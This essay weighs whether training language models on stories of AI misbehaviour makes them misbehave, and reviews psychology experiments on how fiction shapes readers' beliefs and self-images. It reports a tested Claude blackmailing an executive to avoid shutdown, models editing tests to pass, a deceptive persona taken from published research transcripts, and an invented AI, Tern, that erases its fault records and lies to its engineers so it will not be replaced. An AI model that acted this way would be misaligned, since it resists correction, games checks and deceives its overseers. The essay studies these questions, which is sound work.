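# Human reading of villain fiction as an analogy for training language models on stories of misbehaviour

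## The argument and the two things it compares

The villain-reading argument is an analogy about training language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In its everyday form, the argument is that people read about liars, murderers and tyrants all their lives without turning into them, so a model can learn from the same books without turning into one either. These books are examples of misbehaviour narratives, meaning any text, invented or factual, that depicts a person or an AI lying, sabotaging, seizing power or doing similar wrong. Developers train models on a large part of everything people have written, which includes crime novels, histories of conquest, plot summaries of *The Terminator* and forum posts about rogue machines.

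In May 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, said on X that it traced Claude's blackmail in tests to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Rogelberg, *'Maybe me too'*, 2026). In those tests, a year earlier, Claude ran the email system of an invented firm, found a plan to shut Claude down, and threatened to expose an executive's affair unless the firm dropped the plan.

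Elon Musk answered "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, then added "Maybe me too". Others made the same point seriously, saying that the people who warned about dangerous AI had produced it by warning. Those people replied at length, and some of their replies draw on the comparison with human readers. Nearly all of this took place in newsletters, comment threads and posts on X. People still make the villain-reading argument in that kind of informal discussion, as a quick reply that leaves out most of the steps.

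### How a model comes by its conduct

The steps are hard to judge without some idea of how training works, and a story helps. Suppose that the following, invented for the purpose, is one document among the many that a developer collects:

> Tern ran the pumps at a polar research station. On Thursday it read in the maintenance plan that Ruth and Osman, its engineers, would replace it if the main pump failed again. That night the pump failed for eleven minutes. Tern erased the record. In the morning Ruth asked how the pump had done. "Perfectly," said Tern. "It ran all night." Osman crossed the replacement off his list.

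Next-token training adjusts a model so that it gives higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next in a text. The model receives the story up to some point and produces a probability for every token that might follow. When Ruth has asked her question and the quotation marks open, a model early in training might spread its probability over "Badly", "Fine", "It" and thousands of other tokens. The next token in the document is "Perfectly", so the training procedure changes the numbers inside the model very slightly, in the direction that would have made "Perfectly" more probable at that point. It does the same for every other token in the story and for every other document. The procedure therefore makes a lie more probable at this point in the story, in the same way that it makes "pumps" more probable after "Tern ran the".

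Pretraining is the long first phase of training, on a huge body of text. It produces a base model, which continues any text it is given and has no fixed role. It will continue a recipe from the first lines, and it will continue the account of Tern's Thursday into Thursday night, quite possibly with a lie in it.

Post-training is the shorter phase that shapes the base model into an assistant. The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* divides it into two parts. In one, developers reinforce answers that fit the values they want, such as honesty or refusing to help with bombs. In the other, the model practises on coding, mathematics and other problems with checkable answers, and developers reinforce whatever strategies succeed. The assistant persona is the character that the finished model presents to users.

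The worry is that a model that has learned to predict Tern and thousands of similar characters may one day, as an assistant, falsely tell its own engineers that a pump ran all night. Nobody in the dispute objects to a base model writing Tern's lie convincingly, which is what pretraining is for.

### The premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. People read a great deal about villains and rarely become like them.
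2. Certain features of human reading explain this.
3. Next-token training shares those features, or has substitutes that do the same work.
4. So next-token training on misbehaviour narratives does not by itself make a model misbehave.

The everyday version of the argument has only the first line and the last. It goes from human reading to model training, a very different kind of thing, with no step in between. An account of what protects human readers, together with some reason to think that training supplies the same protection, would connect the two.

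Several things might protect a human reader from the villain's influence. A twelve-year-old who reads about Tern knows that Tern does not exist, and she had views about lying before she opened the book. She doesn't speak Tern's lines as she reads, and if she tries the trick on her parents, they will object. A model starts pretraining with random parameters and no views about anything, and training pushes it towards producing Tern's line itself. These differences may matter less than they seem to, because by the time a model is trained on any particular story, it has already been trained on a great deal of other text, including text about why lying is wrong.

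Two expressions in the argument can mislead, and the first is "rarely". Among human readers it means that few people are affected, but a developer runs one model in an enormous number of conversations. If a model held a hundred million conversations a day and lied as Tern does in one in a million of them, it would tell a hundred such lies daily. Whether that counts as "rarely" depends on what the lies are about.

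The other is "by itself". Stories that don't make a model misbehave on their own could still contribute when something else is missing. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) suggest that the blackmail had a combined cause of this kind. They suggest that Claude's safety training did not cover such situations, so the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on its pretraining prior, the conduct it expected of an AI from pretraining alone. If they are right, the conclusion of the villain-reading argument could be literally true and the worry about stories still justified.

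### Three strengths of the conclusion

People who think the stories are harmless mean at least three different things by "harmless", and evidence that refutes one of these claims may not refute another.

Some people who make this argument mean that the stories have no effect on conduct at all. A science-fiction writer took roughly this view in a comment under Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. The writer argued that AIs misbehave in both fiction and reality because, from the AI's point of view, it is the reasonable thing to do. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that has more power and stays switched on, so a sufficiently able planner will seek both. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. On this view, Tern could work out that erasing the record would keep it in its job without having read any stories.

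Simon Lermen (2026), in *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, argues similarly about superhuman AI. "Hyperstition" here is the idea that writing about misaligned AI (AI whose aims depart from what its developers intend) helps to bring it about. Lermen gives the example of a model that has enough knowledge of code to work out, without needing a story about cheating, that it can pass a programming task's tests by editing them.

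This reasoning establishes another important way for a model to come to misbehave, but it does not rule out stories as a cause. A model could work out that a lie would benefit it and also be more willing to tell it because the AIs in its training text lied. Lermen concedes something similar, writing that training directly on the behaviour of evil AI characters seems strictly worse than leaving it out, and weakly favours filtering out characters such as Skynet, the murderous network in the *Terminator* films.

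A more modest claim is that the effect exists but is small beside other influences. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes this claim in reply to critics who told it to stop publishing scenarios in which AI goes wrong, lest they come true. The group considers pretraining a minority influence on a model's values. Its main evidence is Claude 4, a model family from 2025, which mostly behaved like the helpful assistant its post-training aimed for and hardly at all like the Terminator. Claude even seemed to share its maker's interest in altruism and animal rights, which most internet text and most fictional robots do not display. The group calls any single new story "a drop in the ocean".

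A example with made-up numbers illustrates the argument. If a model can play only two characters, an honest assistant and a Tern, the odds might start out even. If misbehaviour narratives then multiply the odds of a Tern by four and post-training divides them by a million, the result is 1 to 250,000, compared with 1 to 1,000,000 without the stories. The stories have quadrupled the risk, but it remains tiny. This reassurance fails in situations that post-training has not reached, where the odds remain 4 to 1 in favour of a Tern.

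That possibility is awkward for the group's main example, Claude 4, because models in that family also resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's tests. Good behaviour in ordinary conversation is evidence about the situations that post-training covers. One reader made this objection in a comment on the group's post, suggesting that a model far outside those situations goes back to playing characters from pretraining. The reader's example was a chatbot that feeds a user's delusions, much as Iago manipulates Othello. This explanation is a guess, and the same behaviour would also result if post-training had rewarded flattery that pleased users. The group also expects post-training to take a growing share of the computing used to train a model and to gain a correspondingly larger influence over the model's values, though it admits knowing of no formal argument that links the two.

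In the remaining version of the argument, stories do influence a model, but a well-formed character resists their influence. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #168*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter, that anything ever written down can become a template for behaviour, and that a model can fall into following it when the context is similar enough, as a visitor to Rome does what the Romans do. A good person or AI, he says, will notice when the local custom is bad and decline to follow it. Most people would probably say the same about their own reading of crime novels. This version is also the most demanding, because it protects only a model that already has such a character. Mowshowitz accepts this, arguing that a mind that follows the bad template was only ever well behaved in particular contexts, not good in general, and that it is better to find that out early.

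### The argument that a sound method would not care

People often add a related argument, that an alignment method was never sound if it fails because somebody wrote about its failure. (Alignment is the work of making an AI's aims and conduct what its developers intend.) Mowshowitz writes that if a method fails because of a few stories, "it doesn't work even without the stories". He quotes a similar argument from Daniel Eth, another participant in the debate. Eth points out that the rogue AI is a common trope which no internet forum invented, that developers who think the posts are the problem can filter them out, and that a strategy ought to work even though someone will write about AI going wrong.

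According to the AI Futures Project, switching on a superintelligence while hoping that odd details of its pretraining do not decide its behaviour would be like getting locked in a self-driving car that takes its destination from the sum of all human text, and then begging people never to write about Death Valley.

This is a persuasive standard for systems that could do irreversible harm, but it does not support the claim that models can safely learn from misbehaviour narratives. The standard would still apply if the stories had a very large effect, and a worse effect would mean a worse method. It also does not show that attention to the training text is pointless. A developer who leaves out some stories or adds others makes the choice of text part of the method, which can then be judged as a whole. The argument is stronger as a claim about blame. Lermen says directly that if stories about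 murderous machines did produce a murderous machine, the responsibility would lie with the company that trained on them and went ahead, not with novelists who had no idea their books would be used that way.

### Turner's opposing case

More than a year before Anthropic's statement, Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made the opposing case in a post under the name TurnTrout (2025), *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. His hypothesis, self-fulfilling misalignment, is that pretraining a model to predict text about powerful AIs with bad goals makes it more likely to adopt bad goals itself.

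In rough outline, the model would form an expectation from Tern and many similar texts about how AIs behave in general, not just about pumps. Post-training would then give the model the role of an AI, so the expectation would apply to its own behaviour. Wherever post-training had left that behaviour open, the model would act in line with the expectation.

Transformer describes an experiment that shows something like the second half of this on a harmless subject. Researchers trained a model further on data with lines such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they then told the model in a prompt that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. The lines described the chatbot but included no samples of its German, so the model had turned a description into its own behaviour after a cue that the description applied to it.

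The comparison with human readers is weak here, because the twelve-year-old has no reason to treat Tern as information about herself. A closer human case would be a girl who grows up reading books in which nearly every child from one particular village steals, and whose teachers then tell her every day that she comes from that village.

Turner has less evidence from deployed systems. He observes that many of the failures researchers find in models closely match failures that people had earlier described online. The writers may have predicted correctly, researchers may be finding what they look for, or the writing may have helped cause the failures. The match alone doesn't show which. Anthropic's report on Claude 4, which Transformer also cites, describes a more specific case. During training, the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's earlier research, probably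 because published transcripts of that research had ended up in the training text. Those transcripts were records of experiments, so the text doesn't have to be a novel for a model to pick up such a character. Turner told Transformer that the hypothesis was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was likely real. Researchers have since pretrained models on controlled mixtures of text to test the hypothesis.

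Turner says the objection that a clever model would discover deception anyway misses his point. He accepts that the model will learn what deception is, but he is concerned that text in which AIs deceive might make it more disposed to deceive. Self-censorship would have a negligible effect among the trillions of tokens in a training set, so he asks developers to change the training rather than asking anyone to stop writing. They could, for instance, filter the text or label it so that the model learns to keep the bad examples apart. He and the AI Futures Project therefore agree that any one author's work has little influence, but they disagree about how much of the influence of the whole mass of text survives post-training.

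It is also unclear which text matters. Lermen suggests that Claude may have learned blackmail from ordinary stories in which one human blackmails another, and may have cast itself as the disgruntled employee. If so, filtering out stories about robots would not remove the cause, and the human villains in the everyday argument would be the relevant ones.

### The same comparison in reverse

People also use the analogy with readers to reach the opposite conclusion, that stories shape models as they shape people. Euronews (2026) opened its report on Anthropic's statement by asking whether its audience had ever felt themselves "identifying a little too strongly with a character", then said that something similar may have happened to Claude. A commenter at Transformer argued that models learn from vivid narratives "just like humans", so AIs need more positive role models.

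The comparison can suggest that training models on stories of misbehaviour is safe or that it is dangerous, depending on what one already believes about how fiction affects people. Many readers believe that a good novel made them kinder and that reading many murder stories did not affect them. Anyone who applies both beliefs to models needs to explain why admirable characters influence readers and wicked ones do not.

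## What readers come to believe from stories they know are invented

Psychologists have tested part of this question by giving people stories and then asking them about the real world. People take beliefs from fiction, and telling them beforehand that a story is invented makes little difference. This matters for the villain-reading argument, whose first premise is that people read about villains and rarely become like them. The usual explanation for that premise is that readers know the story is invented.

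### Being absorbed in a story

Narrative transportation is a state in which a story absorbs a reader's attention, imagery and feelings together. The psychologist Richard Gerrig introduced the metaphor, comparing the reader to a traveller who loses touch with home for a while and returns somewhat changed. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) introduced a questionnaire to measure transportation, with fifteen items each scored from one to seven, for a total between 15 and 105. Readers rate how easily they could picture the events, how much their minds wandered and how hard they found it to put the story out of mind afterwards. On four of the items, they rate how vividly they imagined particular characters or things in the story.

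Transportation differs from liking a story. Someone can admire a neat detective plot while staying aware of the room they are sitting in, and one of the stories that most absorbed Green and Brock's students drew comments such as "Horrifying".

Transportation also differs from identifying with a character, which means seeing events from that character's point of view. A reader can be absorbed in a scene without taking any character's point of view, and the questionnaire asks about the reader's image of a killer as well as of the victim. The distinction is not sharp, though. *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014) includes empathy with the characters in its definition of transportation. Experience-taking, in which readers lose track of themselves and take on a character's thoughts and traits, goes further than either transportation or identification.

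Readers can be absorbed in a story, such as one about dragons, without believing its plot. Absorbed readers do tend to find a story more realistic. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read about a gay man attending his college fraternity's reunion, and the more absorbed they were, the more realistic they found the story. But readers can find a story true to life without thinking that it happened.

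Green and Brock suggest several ways absorption could change beliefs. An absorbed reader may be less inclined to stop and argue. This suggestion draws on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's theory that people accept whatever they read by default and need extra effort to disbelieve it. The twelve-year-old caught up in Tern's bad night at the research station wants to know whether Ruth will find out, and is unlikely to ask whether a real pump controller could erase its own records. Vivid imagery may also make an invented event feel like the reader's own experience, which people give a lot of weight. Affection for a character may lend weight to what that character thinks or suffers.

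### "Murder at the Mall"

Green and Brock took their nine-page main story from *How We Die*, a bestseller by the surgeon Sherwin Nuland. In it, a college student, Joan, takes her little sister Katie to a shopping mall, where a psychiatric patient stabs Katie to death. Nuland was writing about the physiology of dying, so he did not argue for any view about malls or mental illness.

The students then answered questions on matters the story only implied. They said how much they agreed that psychiatric patients should be free to go out unsupervised, and estimated how often stabbings happen in the United States and in Ohio malls. They also answered questions about whether people get what they deserve and whether crime pays.

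In the first experiment, Green and Brock split 97 students at the median transportation score. The more absorbed half gave higher estimates of violence. They were also more in favour of restricting psychiatric patients, scoring about 96 out of 120 compared with 87 for the less absorbed half, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. When Green and Brock pooled their first three experiments, all of which used this story, the more absorbed readers held beliefs closer to the story on every measure.

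People who already think malls are dangerous might find a mall murder more gripping, which could also explain a correlation like this. To check, Green and Brock asked another 50 students about their beliefs five to nine weeks before they read the story. Those earlier beliefs did not predict who became absorbed, but absorption predicted how much beliefs about patients and about justice changed.

The fourth experiment provides better evidence of causation. It used a gentler story, "Two Were Left", about a starving boy and his dog stranded on an ice floe. Each resists the urge to kill the other, and both are alive when a pilot spots them. Some students read the story normally. Others had to look for words too hard for a fourth-grader, a task meant to make them less absorbed in the story. The task reduced absorption from about 64 to 59. On a seven-point index of beliefs about loyalty and friendship,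 the normal readers averaged 4.86 and those looking for hard words averaged 4.65. A comparison group of 135 students who had not read the story averaged 4.50.

The story changed readers' beliefs, and did so less when something interfered with absorption, but the evidence on how this happens is weaker. In the second experiment, Green and Brock asked readers to go back over the murder story and circle any "false notes", or parts that did not ring true. The more absorbed readers circled about four on average and the less absorbed more than ten, which fits the idea that absorption reduces objections. The sample was too small to test whether having fewer objections explained the change in beliefs. Liking for the two sisters, which also rose with absorption, accounted for the effect on only one belief measure in the third experiment, the statement that crime doesn't pay.

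All these measurements also took place in the same session as the reading. As Green and Brock acknowledge, a student who has just read about a stabbing in a mall may simply have it in mind when asked how common such stabbings are.

### What the word "fiction" did

In each of the four experiments, some students were told that the story was true and others that it was invented. In the first, half the students read "Murder at the Mall" in narrow newspaper columns, as a report from the *Akron Beacon Journal*. The other half read it as the fiction feature of a literary magazine, with a notice that any resemblance to real people was coincidental. In the third experiment, another group was told that the story was a doctor's dream.

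Across the full samples, these labels changed neither the readers' absorption nor their beliefs. There is an obvious objection, which is that the students may not have noticed the labels. In each of the first three experiments about a third of them later gave the wrong answer, or no answer, when asked whether the story was true. The most common mistake was to say that the fictional version had really happened. (It had, so these readers were wrong about the label and right about Katie.)

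Among the students who remembered correctly, the results are less consistent. In the second experiment, those who thought they were reading a true report held stricter views on psychiatric patients than the fiction readers did (96 against 85) and agreed more strongly that crime doesn't pay. The third experiment found a weaker difference on patients in the same direction. In the first, however, the only difference was in the opposite direction, as the fiction readers gave higher estimates of violence.

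In their fourth experiment, Green and Brock made sure students knew which label their story had by asking them to circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" before they began reading, then giving them the right answer. Only one of the 84 fiction readers got the label wrong afterwards, yet the label still made no detectable difference to beliefs. An experiment of this size, with roughly 80 people per label, would very probably detect a label that eliminated the story's effect, but could easily miss one that halved it.

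Readers do pay some attention to the distinction. Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017) cite experiments in which people read factual texts faster than fictional ones. But it makes sense that the label does little to keep stories from changing beliefs of this kind. Readers learn from the word "fiction" that there was no Katie and no such afternoon, but not how often people are stabbed in malls or how closely hospitals supervise their patients, and novelists usually get much of that background right. Someone who has read many sea stories knows something true about how ships turn into the wind. Likewise, knowing that Tern does not exist doesn't help the girl judge whether station computers in general can be trusted.

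### False facts in the dialogue

A general impression of danger is hard to judge as right or wrong. Another group of experiments avoided this problem by planting specific claims, some of them plainly false, in the characters' conversation. Appel and Mara (2013) describe the first kind of study as testing beliefs that follow from a story's main message, and the second as testing beliefs that follow from its characters' remarks.

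Researchers have most often studied this with *The Kidnapping*, a story that Gerrig and Deborah Prentice introduced in 1991. A radical group seizes a student called Brad, and the ending reveals that his parents and friends staged the kidnapping. During the story, the characters chat about health and other everyday subjects. In one version a character might say that most mental illness is contagious or that brushing is bad for the teeth, and in another the character says the opposite. Readers who had seen a false claim then took longer to judge the matter correctly.

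Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis (1997) measured how far students agreed with weak, unsupported claims after reading them in stories set either at their own university or at another one. Students moved towards agreeing with the claims, including blatantly false ones, but only when the story was set at the other university. This suggested that a familiar setting makes readers more wary. Appel and Richter (2007) note in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* that later experiments did not support this, finding the effect in both familiar and unfamiliar settings.

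Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, used a general-knowledge test instead of agreement ratings. Students read short stories containing true and false information about the world (an invented example would be a character mentioning that Sydney is the capital of Australia). After a short delay, they answered factual questions. Reading a fact in a story made students more likely to give it as an answer, whether it was true or false, and rereading the story strengthened the effect. The students knew they were drawing on the stories, but they were also more likely to believe they had known the answers before the experiment, even wrong answers that people rarely gave without having read the story.

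In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Marsh and Lisa Fazio warned students that the stories contained errors, but the students relied on the errors just as heavily. Making the prose easier, to leave readers more attention for catching mistakes, did not help either. Stopping readers after every sentence to ask whether it contained an error did reduce their reliance on the errors. Even then, according to a summary by Dreyer (2013), students later repeated about 5% of the errors they had spotted.

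In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), stories containing factual errors misled students just as effectively when they already knew the correct fact as when they did not, even on questions they had earlier answered correctly with the highest confidence. This weakens the argument that a story cannot easily disturb what human readers already know. However, the study tested factual knowledge, and people may hold a moral conviction more firmly than a fact such as the name of a capital city.

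Absorption in the story may not be what leads readers to pick up false information in these experiments. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* gives reasons to expect that absorption could either increase or reduce this effect. An absorbed reader has less access to what they already know and so may miss an error, but they may also be too busy following the characters to take in a passing remark about geography.

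Appel and Richter asked whether such beliefs last. They expanded *The Kidnapping*, moved its setting to Heidelberg and added a love story, because pilot readers had found it not very literary. Fifty-eight people read one of two versions, each containing eight true and eight false claims, and 23 others read an excerpt from an unrelated novel. Participants rated their agreement with the claims on a nine-point scale, half of them immediately and half two weeks later.

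People who had just read a false claim held beliefs 0.34 points further from the truth than the comparison group. After two weeks the gap was 0.61 points. True claims had no reliable effect at either time, presumably because most people already believed them. Appel and Richter call the growing effect of false claims an absolute sleeper effect. They suggest that readers forget that a claim came from a novel before they forget the claim itself.

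The evidence that the false beliefs lasted two weeks is much stronger than the evidence that they grew. Different people answered at the two times, about 29 in each group, and on its own the rise from 0.34 to 0.61 could be due to chance in groups of that size. The statistical test that supports the growth compares false claims with true ones, whose scores drifted slightly upwards over the fortnight. The persistence of the false beliefs answers the worry that such experiments only measure what readers can most easily recall at that moment.

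### How large the effect is

*Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combines the results of many experiments on stories and persuasion. It reports correlations, where 0 means that reading a story had no effect and 1 would mean that it fully determined the outcome. The last column below converts each correlation into the chance that a randomly chosen person who was given the story ends up closer to its view than a randomly chosen person who was not. The conversion assumes groups of equal size and bell-shaped scores.

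| Outcome | Studies | Participants | Correlation | Chance of being closer to the story's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 37 | 7,376 | 0.17 | about 60% |
| Attitudes | 40 | 7,132 | 0.19 | about 61% |
| Intentions | 28 | 5,211 | 0.17 | about 60% |
| Behaviours | 5 | 978 | 0.23 | about 63% |

If stories had no effect on beliefs, the last column would read 50%. Exposure to the story accounts for about 3% of the variation in people's beliefs. This effect on any one reader is small, but it comes from a single story, and most people encounter thousands. Whether the effects add up depends on whether the stories are consistent with one another. A hundred films that portray psychiatric patients as killers might change beliefs more than one film would, whereas the effects of films with varied portrayals could largely cancel out.

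The true average may be lower. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* pooled 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found a correlation of only 0.063, which corresponds to about 54% in the terms of the table. Audio and video stories had a significant effect but printed ones did not, which counts against any strong claim about how novels affect people. Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, examined 30 systematic reviews and found that stories generally persuade better than the alternatives, though results were mixed when the alternative was statistics.

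The meta-analysis by van Laer and colleagues, which covers 132 effect sizes from 76 articles, examines what is associated with how transported readers are, rather than the average effect of stories. Those associations could be strong even if the average effect is weak, because many readers are barely transported.

Braddock and Dillard found mixed results on whether fictional stories persuade less than factual ones. They found no significant difference in the effect on intentions, according to The Decision Lab's *Can stories change us?*. These results and Green and Brock's experiments are consistent with a fiction label somewhat weakening a story's influence in some settings, but they don't support the idea that the label prevents that influence.

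### Beliefs and the villain's character

None of these experiments tested whether reading "Murder at the Mall" made people more like the killer. The students answered questions about malls, patients and justice, and rated how likeable the two sisters were. These results therefore don't contradict the first premise of the villain-reading argument, since people can change their minds about several things after reading about a killer without having any greater wish to kill.

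The direction of the change is mildly encouraging. The more absorbed readers felt more warmly towards the victim and agreed more strongly that crime doesn't pay. Absorption drew them towards the story's point of view, which was not the killer's. This may partly explain why people expect admirable characters to influence readers and wicked ones not to, since most stories favour the admirable ones. But both of Green and Brock's stories clearly did so too, so we can't infer much from either result about a novel narrated by a charming murderer, or a heist film that favours the thieves.

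This evidence weakens the usual explanation for the premise more than the premise itself. If knowing that a story is invented protected readers, it should have protected their beliefs too, and it mostly didn't. The explanation could still be right if this knowledge stops readers from adopting a character's aims and habits but not from believing the story's claims about the world. That would need its own evidence.

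Beliefs also affect what people do. A reader who comes to believe from office novels that everyone pads their expenses may start padding their own, even without admiring any of the characters. Braddock and Dillard's figure for behaviour comes from only five studies, but it suggests that stories influence actions as well as opinions.

"Murder at the Mall" led some readers to generalise from one violent patient to psychiatric patients as a group. A similar belief about AIs could be enough to cause trouble in a language model, if Turner is right that a model applies to itself what it has learned about AIs. The human equivalent would be a psychiatric patient who read the story and came to the same view of psychiatric patients. Green and Brock used questionnaires to ask students what they thought of such patients, but did not ask any patients whether the story affected how they saw themselves.

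## Whether readers take on the traits of characters

Green and Brock asked readers about malls and patients, but other psychologists have given people a story and then asked them about themselves, for instance how shy or hard-working they are. The answers sometimes shift slightly towards the character's traits, sometimes slightly away, and often don't change. Nearly all of these experiments used ordinary characters such as students and parents, which limits what we can learn from them about villains.

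### Enjoying Iago without siding with him

A reader can love Iago, the officer in Shakespeare's *Othello* who convinces Othello that his faithful wife has betrayed him, and still hope that somebody stops him. She looks forward to his scenes, and she knows his mind better than any other character's because he keeps explaining his schemes to the audience.

This reader likes Iago in the sense that she enjoys having him on stage. Identification goes further, and in most accounts includes both seeing things as the character does and wanting what he wants. She does only the first, since she follows Iago's reasoning but wants his plan to fail. She is even further from experience-taking, a concept that the psychologists Kaufman and Libby introduced in *Changing Beliefs and Behavior Through Experience-Taking* (2012). A reader who lost herself in Iago in this way would resent Othello for promoting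 another man and feel relieved each time a lie worked.

A reader can be absorbed by Iago for five acts while remaining a spectator. In one of Kaufman and Libby's experiments, the correlation between absorption and experience-taking was only 0.14, too weak to distinguish from zero.

Their questionnaire would not describe her well, though. It averages seven items, including getting "inside the character's head" and feeling what the character felt. She would agree strongly with the first and reject the second, so she might get the same middling score as a bored reader who half agreed with everything. This would be a problem in a study of villains, though it hardly matters for a story about a likeable student.

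### A shy student and a mirror

Kaufman and Libby's first experiments used a story narrated by a new student who goes to a party, dreads having to sing a karaoke duet, looks for a quiet corner and leaves early. Readers then rated their own introversion. Kaufman and Libby expected that people who were thinking about their own identity would find it harder to take on someone else's.

In one experiment with 53 students, half first read that the researchers had no interest in them as individuals and had given them a code number. These students reported more experience-taking than the others and rated themselves as more introverted (5.87 compared with 4.91 on a nine-point scale).

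Another 123 students read in cubicles containing a large mirror, which faced either them or the wall. Some read about the shy student, some about an outgoing one, and some about a student who does morning chores and then helps clean up the campus. The table gives their average ratings of their own introversion.

| Story | Mirror facing the wall | Mirror facing the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Shy student | 4.70 | 3.44 |
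| Outgoing student | 2.93 | 3.66 |
| Chores and clean-up | 3.03 | 2.77 |

Readers of the shy story rated themselves 1.67 points more introverted than readers of the chores story when the mirror was turned away, but only 0.67 points more when they could see themselves. Distraction is an unlikely explanation, because the mirror did not make readers less absorbed or worse at remembering the story. Seeing their own faces removed more than half of the effect, so readers' sense of who they are may greatly limit a character's influence.

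The type of character mattered too. Readers reported the most experience-taking with the outgoing student and the least with the shy one. Kaufman and Libby suggest that people more readily put themselves in the place of characters whose traits they value. If so, readers who disapprove of murder should report less experience-taking with a murderer than with a shy student.

### The voting experiment

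Kaufman and Libby's best-known experiment tested whether a story affected readers' behaviour. In the week before Ohio's 2008 presidential primary, 82 Ohio State University students read about Paul, a student who gets through car trouble, rain and a long queue to vote. Paul either told the story himself or appeared in the third person, and he attended either Ohio State or Denison, another university in the state. After the election, the researchers asked the readers whether they had voted.

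When Paul told the story in the first person and attended Ohio State, like the readers, 65% said yes, compared with 29% when he attended Denison. When the story was in the third person, 25% said yes if the character attended Ohio State and 43% if he attended Denison. Kaufman and Libby conclude that first-person narration and having something in common with the character work together to increase experience-taking, and that experience-taking then influenced what people did.

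That would be a remarkable effect for a few pages of fiction, and there are reasons to doubt its size. Each version had only about twenty readers, so chance could move any of these percentages by twenty points in either direction. The version with the least to draw readers in, a third-person story about a student elsewhere, had the second-highest reported turnout. Readers of every version had also expressed similar intentions to vote, and the researchers relied on readers' own reports of whether they voted.

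A further experiment tested the effect of revealing late that a character belongs to a different group from the reader. Seventy heterosexual men read about a student called John. Those who learned two-thirds of the way through that he had a boyfriend reported more experience-taking than those who learned it in the first paragraph, and about as much as those who read that he had a girlfriend. The late-reveal group also expressed more favourable attitudes towards gay men. Kaufman and Libby did not test this with villains, but a novelist who hides the narrator's crime until the final chapters may overcome a reader's reluctance in the same way.

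### The football hooligan

*A Story about a Stupid Person Can Make You Act Stupid* (Appel, 2011) used a much less appealing character, a xenophobic football hooligan named Meier who struggles to understand the motto on his calendar, quarrels with his Turkish neighbour, gets drunk and fights at a match. Students at an Austrian university read about him in a short film script, then answered 30 difficult general-knowledge questions.

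Eighteen students who had read an unrelated script got about 37% of the questions right. The 34 who read about Meier in the ordinary way got about 31%, or between one and two fewer correct answers. Another 29 had to underline every passage in which they differed from Meier and list the five most remarkable differences. They scored almost the same as the students who had read the unrelated script. The paper's title also says that such a story can make readers act "smart", but looking for differences only removed the drop in scores.

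Appel's evidence that the story lowered scores is weak. He tested only for the drop he had predicted. The more usual test, for a change in either direction, would have just missed significance.

The research he built on has also held up poorly when retested. In 1998, Ap Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg reported that people did better on general knowledge questions after thinking about professors, and worse after thinking about football hooligans. Twenty years later, 23 laboratories repeated the comparison with more than four thousand people and found practically no difference. This doesn't show that Appel's result was wrong, because reading a script takes more involvement than thinking about a type of person. But it removes much of the reason to expect his result, and a single experiment with 81 people is not enough to make up for that.

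### Moving towards a character or away

In psychology, assimilation is a change towards the character and contrast is a change away from the character. In one explanation, which Appel takes from the psychologist Thomas Mussweiler, people first make a quick overall judgement of whether the character resembles them. Those who see a resemblance then think of further similarities, while those who see none think of differences. These thoughts influence how they describe themselves next. A student who has just recalled forgetting an easy word may feel a little like Meier, and one who has recalled passing her exams may feel cleverer than usual.

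Extreme examples can encourage contrast. Herr (1986), in *Consequences of Priming*, reminded people of either moderately or extremely hostile examples and then had them judge another person. They judged that person to be more hostile after the moderate examples and less hostile after the extreme ones, and they behaved towards the person accordingly. By the same logic, reading about a mass murderer might make readers feel gentle. However, Meier is also an extreme character, and Appel's readers moved towards him if they moved at all. Appel suggests that stories favour assimilation because they lead readers to take a character's perspective.

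Similarity to a character can make readers more or less likely to take on the character's traits. *Stories can influence the self-concept* (Richter, Appel and Calio, 2014) gives the example of a story about a successful painter. A reader who doesn't paint may feel more creative afterwards, while a painter may compare careers and feel like a failure.

The study tested the idea on 689 women recruited online. Some read a magazine column in which the mother of a baby jokes about childcare and shopping. The others read about a passenger accused of dodging a subway fare. All then rated themselves on traits traditionally considered feminine, such as being caring or tender-hearted.

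The column had no overall effect. Women without children rated themselves as slightly more feminine after reading about the mother, but the 173 mothers showed no reliable change. More absorbed readers also shifted their self-ratings slightly towards the character, by about 0.15 points. Each of these differences accounted for about 1% of the variation in the ratings.

Having something in common with the character thus increased experience-taking in Ohio, but being a mother seems to have prevented any change here. The results may differ because of what the reader and character share. Attending the same university as Paul makes his morning easier to imagine without prompting readers to compare themselves with him as students, whereas a mother reading about motherhood has an obvious standard to measure herself against. This is a guess, and mothers differ from other women in many ways that could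 also explain the result, including how much they already know about babies.

Absorption might also determine whether readers shift toward a character's traits or away from them. In *Stories and the self*, Krause and Appel gave 113 students a story about either a diligent or a lazy student preparing a presentation. Overall, the two groups rated their own conscientiousness about equally. Among highly absorbed readers, those who read about the diligent student rated themselves higher than those who read about the lazy one, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ). Among the least absorbed, those who read about the diligent student rated themselves lower, by a slightly larger amount. Readers who argued with the story in their heads also shifted away from the character.

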